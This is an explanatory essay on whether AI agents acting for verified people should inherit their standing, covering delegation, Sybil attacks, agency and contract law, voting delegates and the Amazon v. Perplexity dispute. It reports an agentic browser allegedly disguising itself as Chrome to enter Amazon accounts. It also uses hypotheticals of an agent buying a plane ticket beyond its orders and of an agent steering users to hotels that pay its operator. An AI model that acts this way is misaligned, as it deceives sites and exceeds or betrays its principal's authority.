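# Should AI agents acting for verified humans have the same standing as the people they serve?

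## What does it mean for an AI agent to inherit a person's standing?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for someone. Suppose Ruth has an account with an airline, with a stored card and some frequent-flyer miles. She tells her agent to find and book a seat to Lisbon on Friday for under $300. The agent opens the airline's site, logs in, compares fares, picks a seat and reaches the payment page. The airline has to decide whether to treat the agent as Ruth, since she sent it and could have clicked the same buttons herself, or as a machine that has her password.

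Ruth is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The operator is the company that builds or runs the agent, such as Perplexity or Meta. Operators have their own business interests, which is part of why an airline may hesitate to treat Ruth's agent as it would treat Ruth. Delegation is Ruth's grant of limited authority to the agent, in this case for a particular route, day and budget. The airline can know that the agent is Ruth's without knowing whether she wanted it to spend her miles. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical work, distinguishes identity binding, which establishes whose agent it is, from delegation, which establishes how far its authority goes.

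Standing is what a person may do in a given setting. Inherited standing is the rule that an agent may do what its principal may do, within the task delegated, and counts as that principal. If the airline sells each customer one seat at a promotional price and Ruth has bought hers, her agent can't buy another, because she and the agent count as one customer. An agent she sent to buy a ticket also can't close her account, even though she can, because that is outside the task she delegated.

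An agent can also get the same treatment as Ruth by passing for her, even if no one has granted it her standing. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes how this happens in an agentic browser, a web browser with an agent built in. An agent that shares the user's passwords and cookies (the small files by which a site recognizes a returning visitor) is for practical purposes the user, while one that shares none of them is an anonymous visitor. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls it impersonation when an agent covertly acts as the user, and contrasts this with explicit delegation, where the agent presents a digital pass that names both the user and the agent.

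So an airline can give the agent everything Ruth has and still insist on knowing that it is an agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) include this requirement in their definition of authenticated delegation. A third party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the agent needs.

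### Four things an agent might inherit

Ruth's standing with the airline has at least four parts, and her agent can inherit some of them without the others.

One is entry, which lets Ruth log in, search fares and look at her past trips. Another is a share of something rationed, such as the promotional seat. Free trials and places in a product test work the same way, since anyone may claim one, but only once. A third is the power to commit or declare. When Ruth buys a ticket, she takes on a debt and accepts the fare conditions. At check-in she must also acknowledge that her bags contain no explosives or other prohibited items, as Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* notes. Finally, she may have a vote or a voice, for example, if the airline polls its account holders about which route to open next or runs a forum where they review its lounges.

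Airlines already grant entry and the power to commit separately. In October 2026 Southwest launched a ChatGPT plugin that, according to Travel Noire, lets customers search and compare flights, then sends them to Southwest's own site to buy. This gives ChatGPT limited entry without the power to commit. An agent could also have the power to commit with little entry. South and colleagues propose that an agent buying a flight should have authority to purchase on specific booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. Such an agent could commit Ruth to spending $300 without needing to see anything else in her account.

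An agent can inherit the rest of a person's standing without the right to speak for them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a dating service that might forbid members with a "verified person" account to delegate their conversations to an agent. That rule would not stop an agent from paying the subscription.

A reason to deny an agent one part of a person's standing often doesn't apply to another part. Ruth's agent hasn't seen inside her suitcase, so an airline can reasonably ask Ruth herself what's in it at check-in. That doesn't justify stopping the agent from looking up the price of a seat to Lisbon.

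### Two meanings of "verified human"

An agent can inherit standing only from a person who exists, but Adler and colleagues describe a form of deception in which an agent openly presents itself as an AI and pretends to act for a user who does not exist. A service that wants to extend a person's standing to an agent will therefore usually want a third party to have checked the person. The phrase "verified human" can refer to two different results of such a check.

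A check of legal identity establishes who somebody is: this is Ruth, born on this date, holder of this passport. The other kind of check yields a proof of unique human, a credential showing that its holder is one distinct person, without necessarily showing which one. The "personhood credentials" that Adler and colleagues propose are of this kind. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder then appears at each service under a pseudonym specific to that service, so that neither the issuer nor the services can trace her from one to the next, even if they pool their records. (World's AgentKit, as Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reports, lets a person register agents under a proof of this sort.)

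An identity check and a proof of uniqueness cannot replace each other. An airline that has seen Ruth's passport knows her name, but she can open a second account with the same passport unless the airline compares new accounts with old ones. A proof of uniqueness would catch the second account, but the airline would not know who is on the plane. An injured party would also have nobody to sue. Adler and colleagues point out that legal theories which hold principals liable for their agents require an identifiable principal, and that a personhood credential alone does not provide one.

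Uniqueness is also limited, because each person can hold one credential per issuer and Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution controls access. They accept that a person can then hold a few credentials because they think a small, bounded number still prevents large-scale deception.

Uniqueness protects against the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to take many shares or votes. Say the airline releases fifty seats to Lisbon at $49, one per account. A reseller opens forty accounts under invented names and has an agent buy a seat through each, leaving ten for everybody else. Each purchase follows the rule, even though the airline meant to limit each person to one seat.

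The term comes from computer networking. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. He distinguishes an entity, which is the actual party, from an identity, which is what the party presents to others. If nobody vouches for the match between them, the only direct way for two parties to prove they are distinct is to perform a task that one alone could not. Suppose the airline gives every new account a computing puzzle that the slowest customer's laptop can just solve in the time allowed. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities, so a reseller with forty times that laptop's computing power can pass the test for forty accounts. If the airline doesn't test all the accounts at the same moment, the reseller can reuse the same machines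 for one account after another, without limit.

Sybil attacks can distort bargaining as well as rationing. Adler and colleagues mention an auction site where a would-be buyer invents several bidders who all make low offers, so that the seller thinks the item is worth little.

Running several agents becomes a Sybil attack when the agents (or the accounts) pass for separate people. If Ruth sends three agents after the $49 seat and all three name her as their principal, the airline knows it has one customer. One way to count correctly is to set a per-person limit, which applies to all of one human's agents together, not to each agent or account. Inherited standing implies such a limit wherever the share is one per person, since all three agents count as Ruth.

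### Inheritance, exclusion and handicap

Under an inheritance rule, Ruth's agent logs in, buys the seat on the terms she would have got, and uses up her one promotional fare. A draft US bill, the AI AGENT Act, comes close to making this law. According to the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), individuals would have a right to authorize an agent to act for them online, and large online platforms would have to let the agent in "on the same terms as a user". An airline may or may not count as a large online platform. The agent would get no greater rights of access than the user has. But its operator would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

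The intuition that an agent inherits its user's standing is older than AI. Web engineers have long called a browser a "user agent", meaning that it works for the person and not for the site. Perplexity, which makes an agentic browser, draws on this usage when it insists that user agents are "agents of the user" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*). Amazon instead compares such agents to food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which are separate businesses that stand between a customer and a supplier and have obligations to the supplier. It matters a good deal which comparison fits Ruth's agent better, and both plausibly fit in part, because the agent follows her instructions but runs on a company's servers.

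An exclusion rule bars agents regardless of who sent them. The airline blocks Ruth's agent at the login page or cancels the booking afterwards, and she has to make the booking herself. United Airlines adopted roughly this rule in November 2026 for outside agents that lack its written permission, Travel Noire reports. Ruth keeps all of her own standing under such a rule, but she can't exercise it through an agent.

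A handicap rule admits agents on worse terms than people. The airline might make the agent wait ten minutes before it can reach the $49 seats, charge a fee for agent bookings, or cap what an agent can spend. The AI AGENT Act would allow some of this alongside its right of access. The Office of Senator Warner gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Platforms could set reasonable thresholds for requests, and charge the operator or restrict the agent once it exceeds them. That is a mild handicap, since an agent that browses at a human pace would never reach the thresholds. A ten-minute delay on the sale seats would be severe, because all fifty might be gone by then. A cap on searches that applied equally to everybody, with or without an agent, would not be a handicap rule in this sense, even if only agents ever reached it.

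A service can apply different kinds of rules to different activities. An airline could let agents search freely, make them wait for sale seats, and keep them out of its passenger poll.

An agent can inherit a person's standing without having rights of its own. Ruth's agent has only the standing she lent it, and loses that standing if she revokes the delegation. If the airline turns the agent away unfairly, it has wronged Ruth. The AI AGENT Act likewise gives the right to the individual who appoints the agent, and gives the agent and its operator duties. Someone who thinks AI systems are mere tools can therefore accept inheritance, and whether they might one day be moral persons is a separate question. Adler and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether future AI systems should count as persons, morally or legally.

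### Neutral between whom?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a standard that bears on the choice between these rules, which he calls *credible neutrality* (Buterin, 2020). It applies to mechanisms, which he defines as algorithms plus incentives that turn what many people do or say into a decision. Auctions, elections and the airline's sale are all mechanisms. A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. Ethereum's rule at the time met this standard because it gave two units of its currency to anyone who mined a block (did the computing work that added the next batch of transactions). A rule that gave Bob a thousand coins because the designers knew he had written a lot of code would fail it.

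Buterin gives four rules for building such a mechanism. Its designers should write no specific people or outcomes into it, let the public verify how it runs, keep it simple, and rarely change it. He includes the word "credibly" because a fair mechanism won't keep people together for long unless each of them can see that it is fair and is confident that the others see it too.

He doesn't claim that any mechanism is completely neutral. The mining reward, for example, favours people with access to hardware and cheap electricity. He also warns against rejecting every mechanism that falls short. If only centralized methods can filter out accounts that don't represent a unique human, he is willing to use them for now, even though they are imperfectly neutral. Per-person limits would require the same compromise today if a central issuer did the checking.

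Suppose Ruth and another customer, Tom, both want the last $49 seat. Tom is at his laptop when the sale opens at three in the morning, while Ruth is asleep and has left the job to her agent. If the airline sells to whoever asks first and has no rule about agents, it names no specific people, and the sale looks about as neutral as the mining reward, with the same tilt toward whoever has the better equipment. If the airline bans agents, it still names no specific people, the rule is simple, and Ruth was as free as Tom to set an alarm. But the ban is harder to verify publicly, because an agent that shares Ruth's cookies can look just like Ruth. It also treats two customers with the same kind of account and the same claim to the seat differently because one of them used an agent, and South and colleagues observe that some of the people whom agents represent cannot engage directly.

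Buterin's standard requires neutrality between people, but his essay leaves open whether that includes neutrality between someone with an agent and someone without one.

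## Which acts can a person do through an agent, and which must they do themselves?

If Ruth sent her brother to a ticket office, he would be her human agent, and the existing law of agency would determine the legal effect of his purchase. US courts developed that law case by case. In 2006 the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarized it in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts often follow even though it isn't a statute.

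An agency relationship begins when a principal shows that she wants someone to act for her under her control, and that person agrees to be her agent. The agent's actual authority covers what she told him to do, plus whatever else he reasonably understands her to want. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. He picks a $150 courier, although others would have cost $100 and $75. His employer never mentioned couriers, but she probably has to cover the cost, because a reasonable assistant in that position could have believed she would accept it.

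A principal can also be bound by a deal she didn't want. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent may act for the principal. Suppose Ruth introduces her brother to the ticket clerk as the person who handles her travel, then privately tells him to spend no more than $300. If he buys a $400 ticket, the airline can hold her to it. Desai and Riedl point out that without a rule like this, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and third parties could never rely on agents.

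The brother owes Ruth loyalty, so he must put her interests ahead of his own in everything to do with the job. He can't secretly take a commission from the airline for steering her to a worse flight. Ruth needs this duty because she can't list in advance everything she would object to. If the airline doesn't know whom he represents, he may become a party to the contract, so the airline has somebody to sue even then.

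### An agent that the law treats as a tool

Ruth's software is not an agent in this legal sense. Powell, writing on personhood in agency law, notes that a principal and an agent must both be persons. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu (2026) approvingly quotes the Restatement's comment that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program has no legal capacity to hold rights or take on obligations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it also can't pay damages or appear in court.

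The airline may well prefer treating the software as Ruth's tool to dealing with her brother. If her brother exceeds his authority, and Ruth did nothing to lead the clerk to trust him, she isn't bound by the purchase. A tool has no authority to exceed, so whatever it buys is presumed to be hers. Desai and Riedl mention a hypothetical software agent that receives an order for Japanese cheesecake ingredients and buys a plane ticket to Japan. A human assistant who did this would have acted without actual authority, since he couldn't reasonably have believed that his employer wanted the ticket. The software's owner may have to rely on the law of mistake instead, which is a weaker position. So the tool view can bind a person more tightly than agency law would, and it looks harder to defend the more choices the tool makes.

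Ruth also loses the duty of loyalty, because a tool has no legal duties. If her agent favours hotels that pay its operator a commission, the software has not breached any duty to her. Wu answers that the operator holds the delegated authority and can exceed it. He would have courts ask whom the agent was acting for. An operator may use Ruth's login to do what she asked and whatever is incidental to it, but it exceeds her authority when it uses the session for its own projects. Wu developed this test for disputes over access to computers, such as Amazon v. Perplexity, and it extends fairly naturally to the hotel commission. But an agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and an operator can use its terms of service to deny that it did.

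Desai and Riedl use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent, and don't want courts to apply it to software directly. For example, an airline can let agents in only through an API (a defined interface through which one program makes requests of another) that rejects any request the airline hasn't provided for. They also find that current work on training AI systems leaves out the duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should add them. An agent trained this way would presumably serve Ruth better most of the time, but she would have no legal claim if the training failed.

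### Contracts that no person reads

A person can make contracts through an AI agent, whatever the agent's legal status. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that New York is the exception. Section 14 of the Act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without an individual's review. Such a program can form a contract with a person, or with another such program even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or saw the terms. According to the drafters' comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If Ruth's agent buys a ticket from the airline's booking system while she sleeps, Ruth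 has made a contract with the airline.

The drafters mostly had simple programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stock runs low. They called the electronic agent a tool with no will of its own. But they foresaw that AI might produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if that happened.

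The federal counterpart is the U.S. Congress's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act* (2000), usually called E-SIGN. Under it, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN leaves the harder question of when an action is attributable to other law. Under section 9 of the Uniform Act, a record is attributable to Ruth if it was her act or her tool's, and anyone may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. If she gave the agent her password, its use is evidence that the act was hers, whether or not the agent understood her.

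Section 10 treats mistakes made by people differently from mistakes made by their software. Suppose Ruth is using an airline's automated booking system herself, wants one seat and types 10. If the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the purchase, provided she notifies the airline promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets and hasn't benefited from them. This gives the airline a reason to add a confirmation screen. If her agent orders the ten seats, she can't use that rule, because it covers only errors by individuals. An electronic agent's errors are left to any security procedure the parties agreed on and to the general law of mistake. So Ruth can owe money for her agent's mistaken order without a protection she would have had if she had placed it herself. A legislature that wanted agents to inherit the standing of the people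 they serve would probably want to extend section 10 to cover this case.

Neither statute requires a business to deal with an agent. The Uniform Act applies only between parties who have agreed to transact electronically, and a party that agrees to one electronic transaction may refuse others. E-SIGN also doesn't require private parties to accept electronic records. The airline knows that its contract with Ruth is valid if it sells to her agent, but it can still decline to sell.

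### Representatives a business has to accept

A few statutes do require businesses to deal with someone's representative. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, Ruth can have an "authorized agent" ask a company to delete her data or to stop selling it. The state's regulations define this agent as a natural person or a business entity, so her software can't qualify, but its operator can, with her signed permission. If the request is to delete her data or hand it over, the company may also ask Ruth to verify her own identity or to confirm that she gave permission.

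Another California rule requires companies that sell personal data to obey an opt-out signal that a browser sends automatically to each site it visits, without a representative or signed permission. The signal can only stop a sale of data, so a false one does little damage, and the user can switch it off. Software seems to gain acceptance most easily when its message is this narrow. The risk is greater when an agent asks for a copy of everything a company knows about Ruth, because if the agent doesn't really represent her, her file goes to a stranger.

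The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, defines a "consumer" to include an agent, trustee or representative acting for an individual. Section 1033 of the Act requires financial companies to give consumers information about their accounts on request, in an electronic form they can use, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out in *Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024). Together, the two provisions mean that a bank owes the information to a customer's representative as well as to the customer. Software probably isn't an "agent" here, since lawmakers presumably used the word in its legal sense, but the company that operates it has a better case. Such a company could also use the CFPB's 2024 rule, which requires banks to give data to third parties that consumers authorize. Those third parties must make disclosures and accept limits on how they use the data,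 as Morrison Foerster explains. Section 1033 covers only information, so it doesn't give an agent that can read a customer's balance any right to spend it.

It is doubtful that operators can rely on this for now. The largest institutions were due to comply from April 2026, but that date is no longer a safe planning assumption because of litigation and the CFPB's decision to reconsider the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms*. In August 2025 the CFPB reopened the question of who counts as a consumer's representative, and a year later it sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing the text, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is also moving to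 lift the ban on charging third parties for access. Charging Ruth's operator for data that she could look up free would be a handicap rule. A narrow definition of "representative" could shut most operators out regardless of fees.

### Acts that lose their point when somebody else does them

Examinations are the simplest case of something a person must do themselves. A driving examiner wants to know whether Ruth can drive, and no agent, human or artificial, can help her show that. The help examiners allow depends on which ability they want to measure, not on distrust of machines. They allow calculators in a physics test, for example, but forbid them in an arithmetic test.

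Ruth must also give her own testimony, though here the court needs her knowledge instead of her ability. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness must have personal knowledge of the matter and must swear or affirm that she will tell the truth. Ruth's lawyer can argue for her but can't testify in her place about what she saw at the departure gate. Her AI agent's logs may be good evidence of what the agent did, but somebody still has to explain them, and opposing counsel can't cross-examine them about what Ruth was thinking.

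A sworn declaration adds a personal stake, since a person who swears falsely can go to prison. The Uniform Act permits electronic oaths, and the drafters' example shows what they meant to preserve. A buyer swears an affidavit about defective goods, and a court clerk with the power to administer oaths is in the room with him. He signs electronically, and so does the clerk. The statute has got rid of the paper and the stamp but has kept the buyer and the clerk. An agent could write every word of such an affidavit, as lawyers often do. It can't supply the buyer's belief that the words are true, or go to prison for him. (The declaration Ruth makes about her bags at check-in is a minor relative of this.)

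When someone swears to a document at home rather than in front of a clerk, it is hard to know whether they or their agent did it. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a biometrics company, points out in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that a password or passkey (a login credential stored on a device) doesn't show whether the human or the agent gave an approval. iProov has released a specification that asks for a live face at the moment of approval, which an agent can't provide. A live face is reasonable evidence that the person was there, but it doesn't prove that they read the document. An official of NIST, the US standards agency, has also warned of "consent exhaustion". Someone who has to approve forty requests a day will probably not read the fortieth carefully.

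Wills require presence for a different reason. E-SIGN and the Uniform Act both exclude wills, so other law determines whether an electronic will is valid. In many states, another person may sign a will for the testator at her direction and in her conscious presence. Lawmakers therefore accept that someone else may draft or sign the will, but they want the testator there, usually with witnesses, because an heir may be pressuring her and because she will be dead by the time anyone disputes what she wanted. An AI agent might infer her wishes very well from ten years of her messages, but if a nephew with access to her laptop had told it what to write, no witness would be able to tell.

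The law doesn't really support the common claim that people must vote in person because voting calls for judgement. A voter may choose on a whim or copy their party's list, and no official will ask why. Britain even lets people vote by proxy in public elections if they apply. The proxy must be eligible to vote and can act for at most four people, of whom no more than two may be ordinary residents (the others must be living overseas or serving in the forces, for example).

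The risk of coercion is a much better reason to make people vote for themselves. US federal law lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read choose someone to help them, but not their employer or a union official, who might pressure them. The secret ballot also protects other voters from pressure. Since they can't prove how they voted, bribing or threatening them is pointless. An AI agent would undo this protection, because it needs instructions and keeps a record of what it did. A violent husband could read the instructions, and a vote buyer could supply his own agent and pay for each installation. Postal and proxy votes have some of the same weakness, which governments accept so that they can reach people who would otherwise not vote. The risk would be larger if most of the electorate voted through software that a third party can inspect.

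### Delegating a vote

Corporate shareholders have long voted through others. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, a shareholder may authorize another person to vote her shares as her proxy. She can usually revoke the authority, and it lapses after three years unless the proxy specifies a longer period. "Another person" seems to rule out software as the proxy holder, but she can still use software to decide how to instruct the proxy holder. Company directors generally can't vote by proxy at board meetings, because shareholders elected them for their own judgement, which they must exercise with loyalty to the company.

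Shareholder votes are easier to delegate than political ones. They are usually allotted by share, so ten accounts with ten shares each have no more power than one account with a hundred, and creating fake identities (a Sybil attack) gains nothing. Most shareholders also don't vote by secret ballot, so they don't give up secrecy by delegating.

ExxonMobil set up a very simple automatic delegate in 2025, after staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission indicated that they wouldn't object. An individual shareholder can leave a standing instruction to have her shares voted as the board recommends, and can cancel it or override it for a particular vote. This will probably bring in many votes from people who would otherwise have thrown the paperwork away. But those votes will all follow the board's recommendation, so the higher turnout may not reflect any more independent opinions.

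In his 2018 TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, the physicist César Hidalgo made the far more ambitious proposal of giving each citizen a software delegate that would predict how she would vote on each bill. He thinks that direct democracy fails because people don't have time to study every law, and that representative democracy leaves a few hundred politicians to represent millions of views. The citizen would choose her delegate from an open market and teach it with whatever data she liked, such as her reading habits or a personality test. She could check every prediction herself or let the delegate vote on its own. Hidalgo suggested trying this on a small scale first.

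Two studies give some evidence of how well such predictions work. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on participants' views of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's choices on proposals they hadn't seen better than a rule that assumed everybody sides with their own candidate on everything. That rule is a fairly weak baseline, but it is roughly how party-line voting works. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents matched about 69% of their subjects' answers to a standard social survey. The subjects matched about 81% of their own earlier answers when they retook the survey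 two weeks later.

Park and colleagues report that the agents did 85% as well as the people (69 divided by 81), but that ratio may overstate how well an agent could vote for someone. When Ruth changes her answer after two weeks, she may have been careless, or she may have learned something. If she learned something, her new answer should count, and a delegate built on the old interview would vote against it. Fishkin and colleagues bring random samples of citizens together for several days to discuss policy with briefing papers and experts, and have found that people often change their views considerably. In their 2019 American experiment, Republicans and Democrats came closer together on most of the issues that had divided them most sharply. If a delegate votes on a prediction of what Ruth would say today, she misses the discussion that might have changed her mind.

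But most people never attend such a conversation. Somebody who works two jobs and has never voted on a zoning plan isn't giving up any deliberation when her delegate votes on one. The loss falls on those who would otherwise have thought about the plan, and on the people who would have had to persuade them. The experiments can't settle how much deliberation a society should give up for more participation. It would help to know how many users leave the delegate on automatic after the first month, but no trial of any size has reported this.

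Shared models are a more technical worry. Suppose 10,000 townspeople have delegates, and on any given question each delegate has a 10% chance of casting a vote that its owner would have rejected. If the mistakes are independent, about 1,000 votes will be wrong, give or take 30 (one standard deviation), and in a close contest the errors in each direction will mostly cancel out. Now suppose that the delegates run on one model, so that any two of them have mistakes with a correlation of ρ. With an error rate p and N delegates, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

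p(1 − p) [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ].

If ρ is 0.2, the standard deviation goes from 30 votes to about 1,340. On many questions hardly any delegate will be wrong, and on a few a quarter of them or more will be wrong together, quite possibly in the same direction. More voters wouldn't help, because a larger N shrinks only the part of the variance that doesn't depend on ρ. (The 0.2 is an assumption for the sake of the example. Nobody has measured ρ for political delegates.)

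Human voters also make correlated mistakes, since they watch the same television and follow the same party leaders. But a broadcaster has to persuade people in public, where its opponents can hear and reply. Someone drafting a ballot measure could privately test a thousand wordings on the model that most delegates use and submit the one it is most likely to vote for. The model's developer could also shift many votes with an update, perhaps without meaning to.

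People could use different models, but this would help somewhat less than it appears to, because models from different companies resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A rule modelled on the British one could cap the votes that any single model casts, but the cap would have to be in the thousands or millions, whereas Britain's is four. The law of proxies was not designed for delegates that act for so many people.

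In early 2026, Buterin proposed ways to address some of these problems in decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote through a blockchain on how to spend shared funds and change shared software. Members face far more decisions than they have attention for, so most hand their votes to a prominent delegate and then have little influence. Buterin suggests that each member use a personal AI model that votes based on her writings, her past conversations and what she tells it directly. When her preference on an important decision is unclear, the model should consult her before voting and give her the relevant background.

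Consulting the member when the model is uncertain is the main improvement over a delegate left on automatic, because it saves her attention for the votes where a prediction is least reliable. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A model with a systematic bias may make wrong predictions about thousands of members with high confidence, so that none of them are consulted. Buterin also proposes cryptographic methods that would hide how each member voted and so make bribery harder. These would partly restore the protection of a secret ballot, but they can't stop someone from standing behind her while she sets up the model.

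DAOs are a sensible place to try voting through agents. Members join voluntarily and can leave. Most DAOs weight votes by how many digital tokens each member holds, so an experiment could run without first solving proof of personhood. A good result would not carry over directly to a general election, where voters can't sell their stake and leave, and have a right to an equal vote.

### Comments written by agents

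US regulators must usually invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and must consider the relevant points that people raise, but they need not follow the majority. If an AI-written comment identifies a real flaw in a rule on infusion pumps, the flaw exists whoever found it, and ignoring the comment would only harm the regulator's own work. Ruth may also have her agent write a comment that she reads and approves, which is hardly different from signing a campaign group's form letter.

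In practice, people do count comments, which makes faking them worthwhile. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was behind about 8.5 million of these, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed, and one college student submitted over 7 million under invented names. The people responsible needed only templates and lists of names, not a modern language model. A per-person limit with real verification would have stopped most of the fake comments.

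Language models make fake comments harder to spot because they can word each one differently. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss (2019), then a Harvard student, used a model that is very weak by present standards to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and people who tried to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. He then told the government and withdrew them. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, some written by machine and some by students. The reply rate for the machine-written emails was less than two percentage points lower.

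Verification would show that a real person stands behind each comment, and a per-person limit would stop anyone from sending a thousand, but neither would show whether a comment is sincere. This matters because public comments are often useful more as testimony than as votes. "I am a nurse, and I have seen this pump fail" is worth reading because a nurse saw it fail. If her agent made up that sentence to be more persuasive, the regulator has received false evidence, even though the nurse has proved who she is and agrees with every recommendation in the letter.

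## Can a website turn away an agent that its own customer has sent?

No general rule requires a US business to deal with a customer's agent, but a business that refuses one needs a way to enforce its refusal. Amazon tried to use a federal anti-hacking law against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent called the Assistant. If Amazon had succeeded, a website could have exposed an agent's operator to criminal liability just by objecting to the agent. In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, decided that this use of the law would probably fail, at least against an agent built like Perplexity's.

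### From a demand letter to an injunction

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity went ahead anyway, maintaining that an assistant has the same permissions as its user. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) summarizes Perplexity's later brief to the Ninth Circuit, in which the company argued that an agent shopping at Amazon acts no differently from a person visiting the site with a web browser. On this view, the agent inherits its user's standing. If Ruth may log in to Amazon and buy a kettle, so may her agent, and Amazon has no more say over her choice of agent than over her choice of browser.

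Amazon objected partly to the concealment. Every browser sends the sites it visits a short line of text, the user-agent string, which names the browser. Perplexity could have used this string to announce that the Assistant was active, and chose not to. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of intruding covertly into its store. It sued four days later, alleging that Comet disguises itself as Google Chrome, as PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports. (Comet builds on the same open-source code as Chrome, and some other browsers built on that code also send Chrome's string, so the label alone doesn't prove an intent to deceive.)

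If Perplexity had openly identified the Assistant as an agent, Amazon could have used that information to block it. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable on its own, and a site could make it while promising to admit every agent that complies. Amazon had made no such promise, and an operator has little reason to identify its agent to a site that will use the information to block it.

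On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is under way. The injunction barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of the store. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. A week later, before the order could take effect, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

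### Who entered, and who let them in

The relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA, which allows criminal penalties and civil suits. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must show to win a suit like Amazon's. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer, without authorization or beyond the authorization it had. It must also have obtained information from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet, and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year. The appeal depended on access and authorization. The order in which a court considers them matters, because a company that never accessed Amazon's computers didn't need authorization.

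Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power ran a website that let people see updates from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it also used their Facebook accounts to send promotions for itself. Facebook demanded that Power stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power switched to others. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The judges compared Power to somebody who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban that person from the building even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

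Chesney followed this reasoning. The customers' permission was not enough to let the Assistant in once Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. Under such a rule, an agent has the same standing as the person it serves only until the site objects.

The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States is more helpful to Perplexity. A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job allowed him to search. He broke his department's rules, but the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the CFAA. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" approach, a person either can or can't enter a system, or a particular area of it, regardless of his reasons. The Court also gave "access" the narrow technical meaning of entering a computer system or a part of one.

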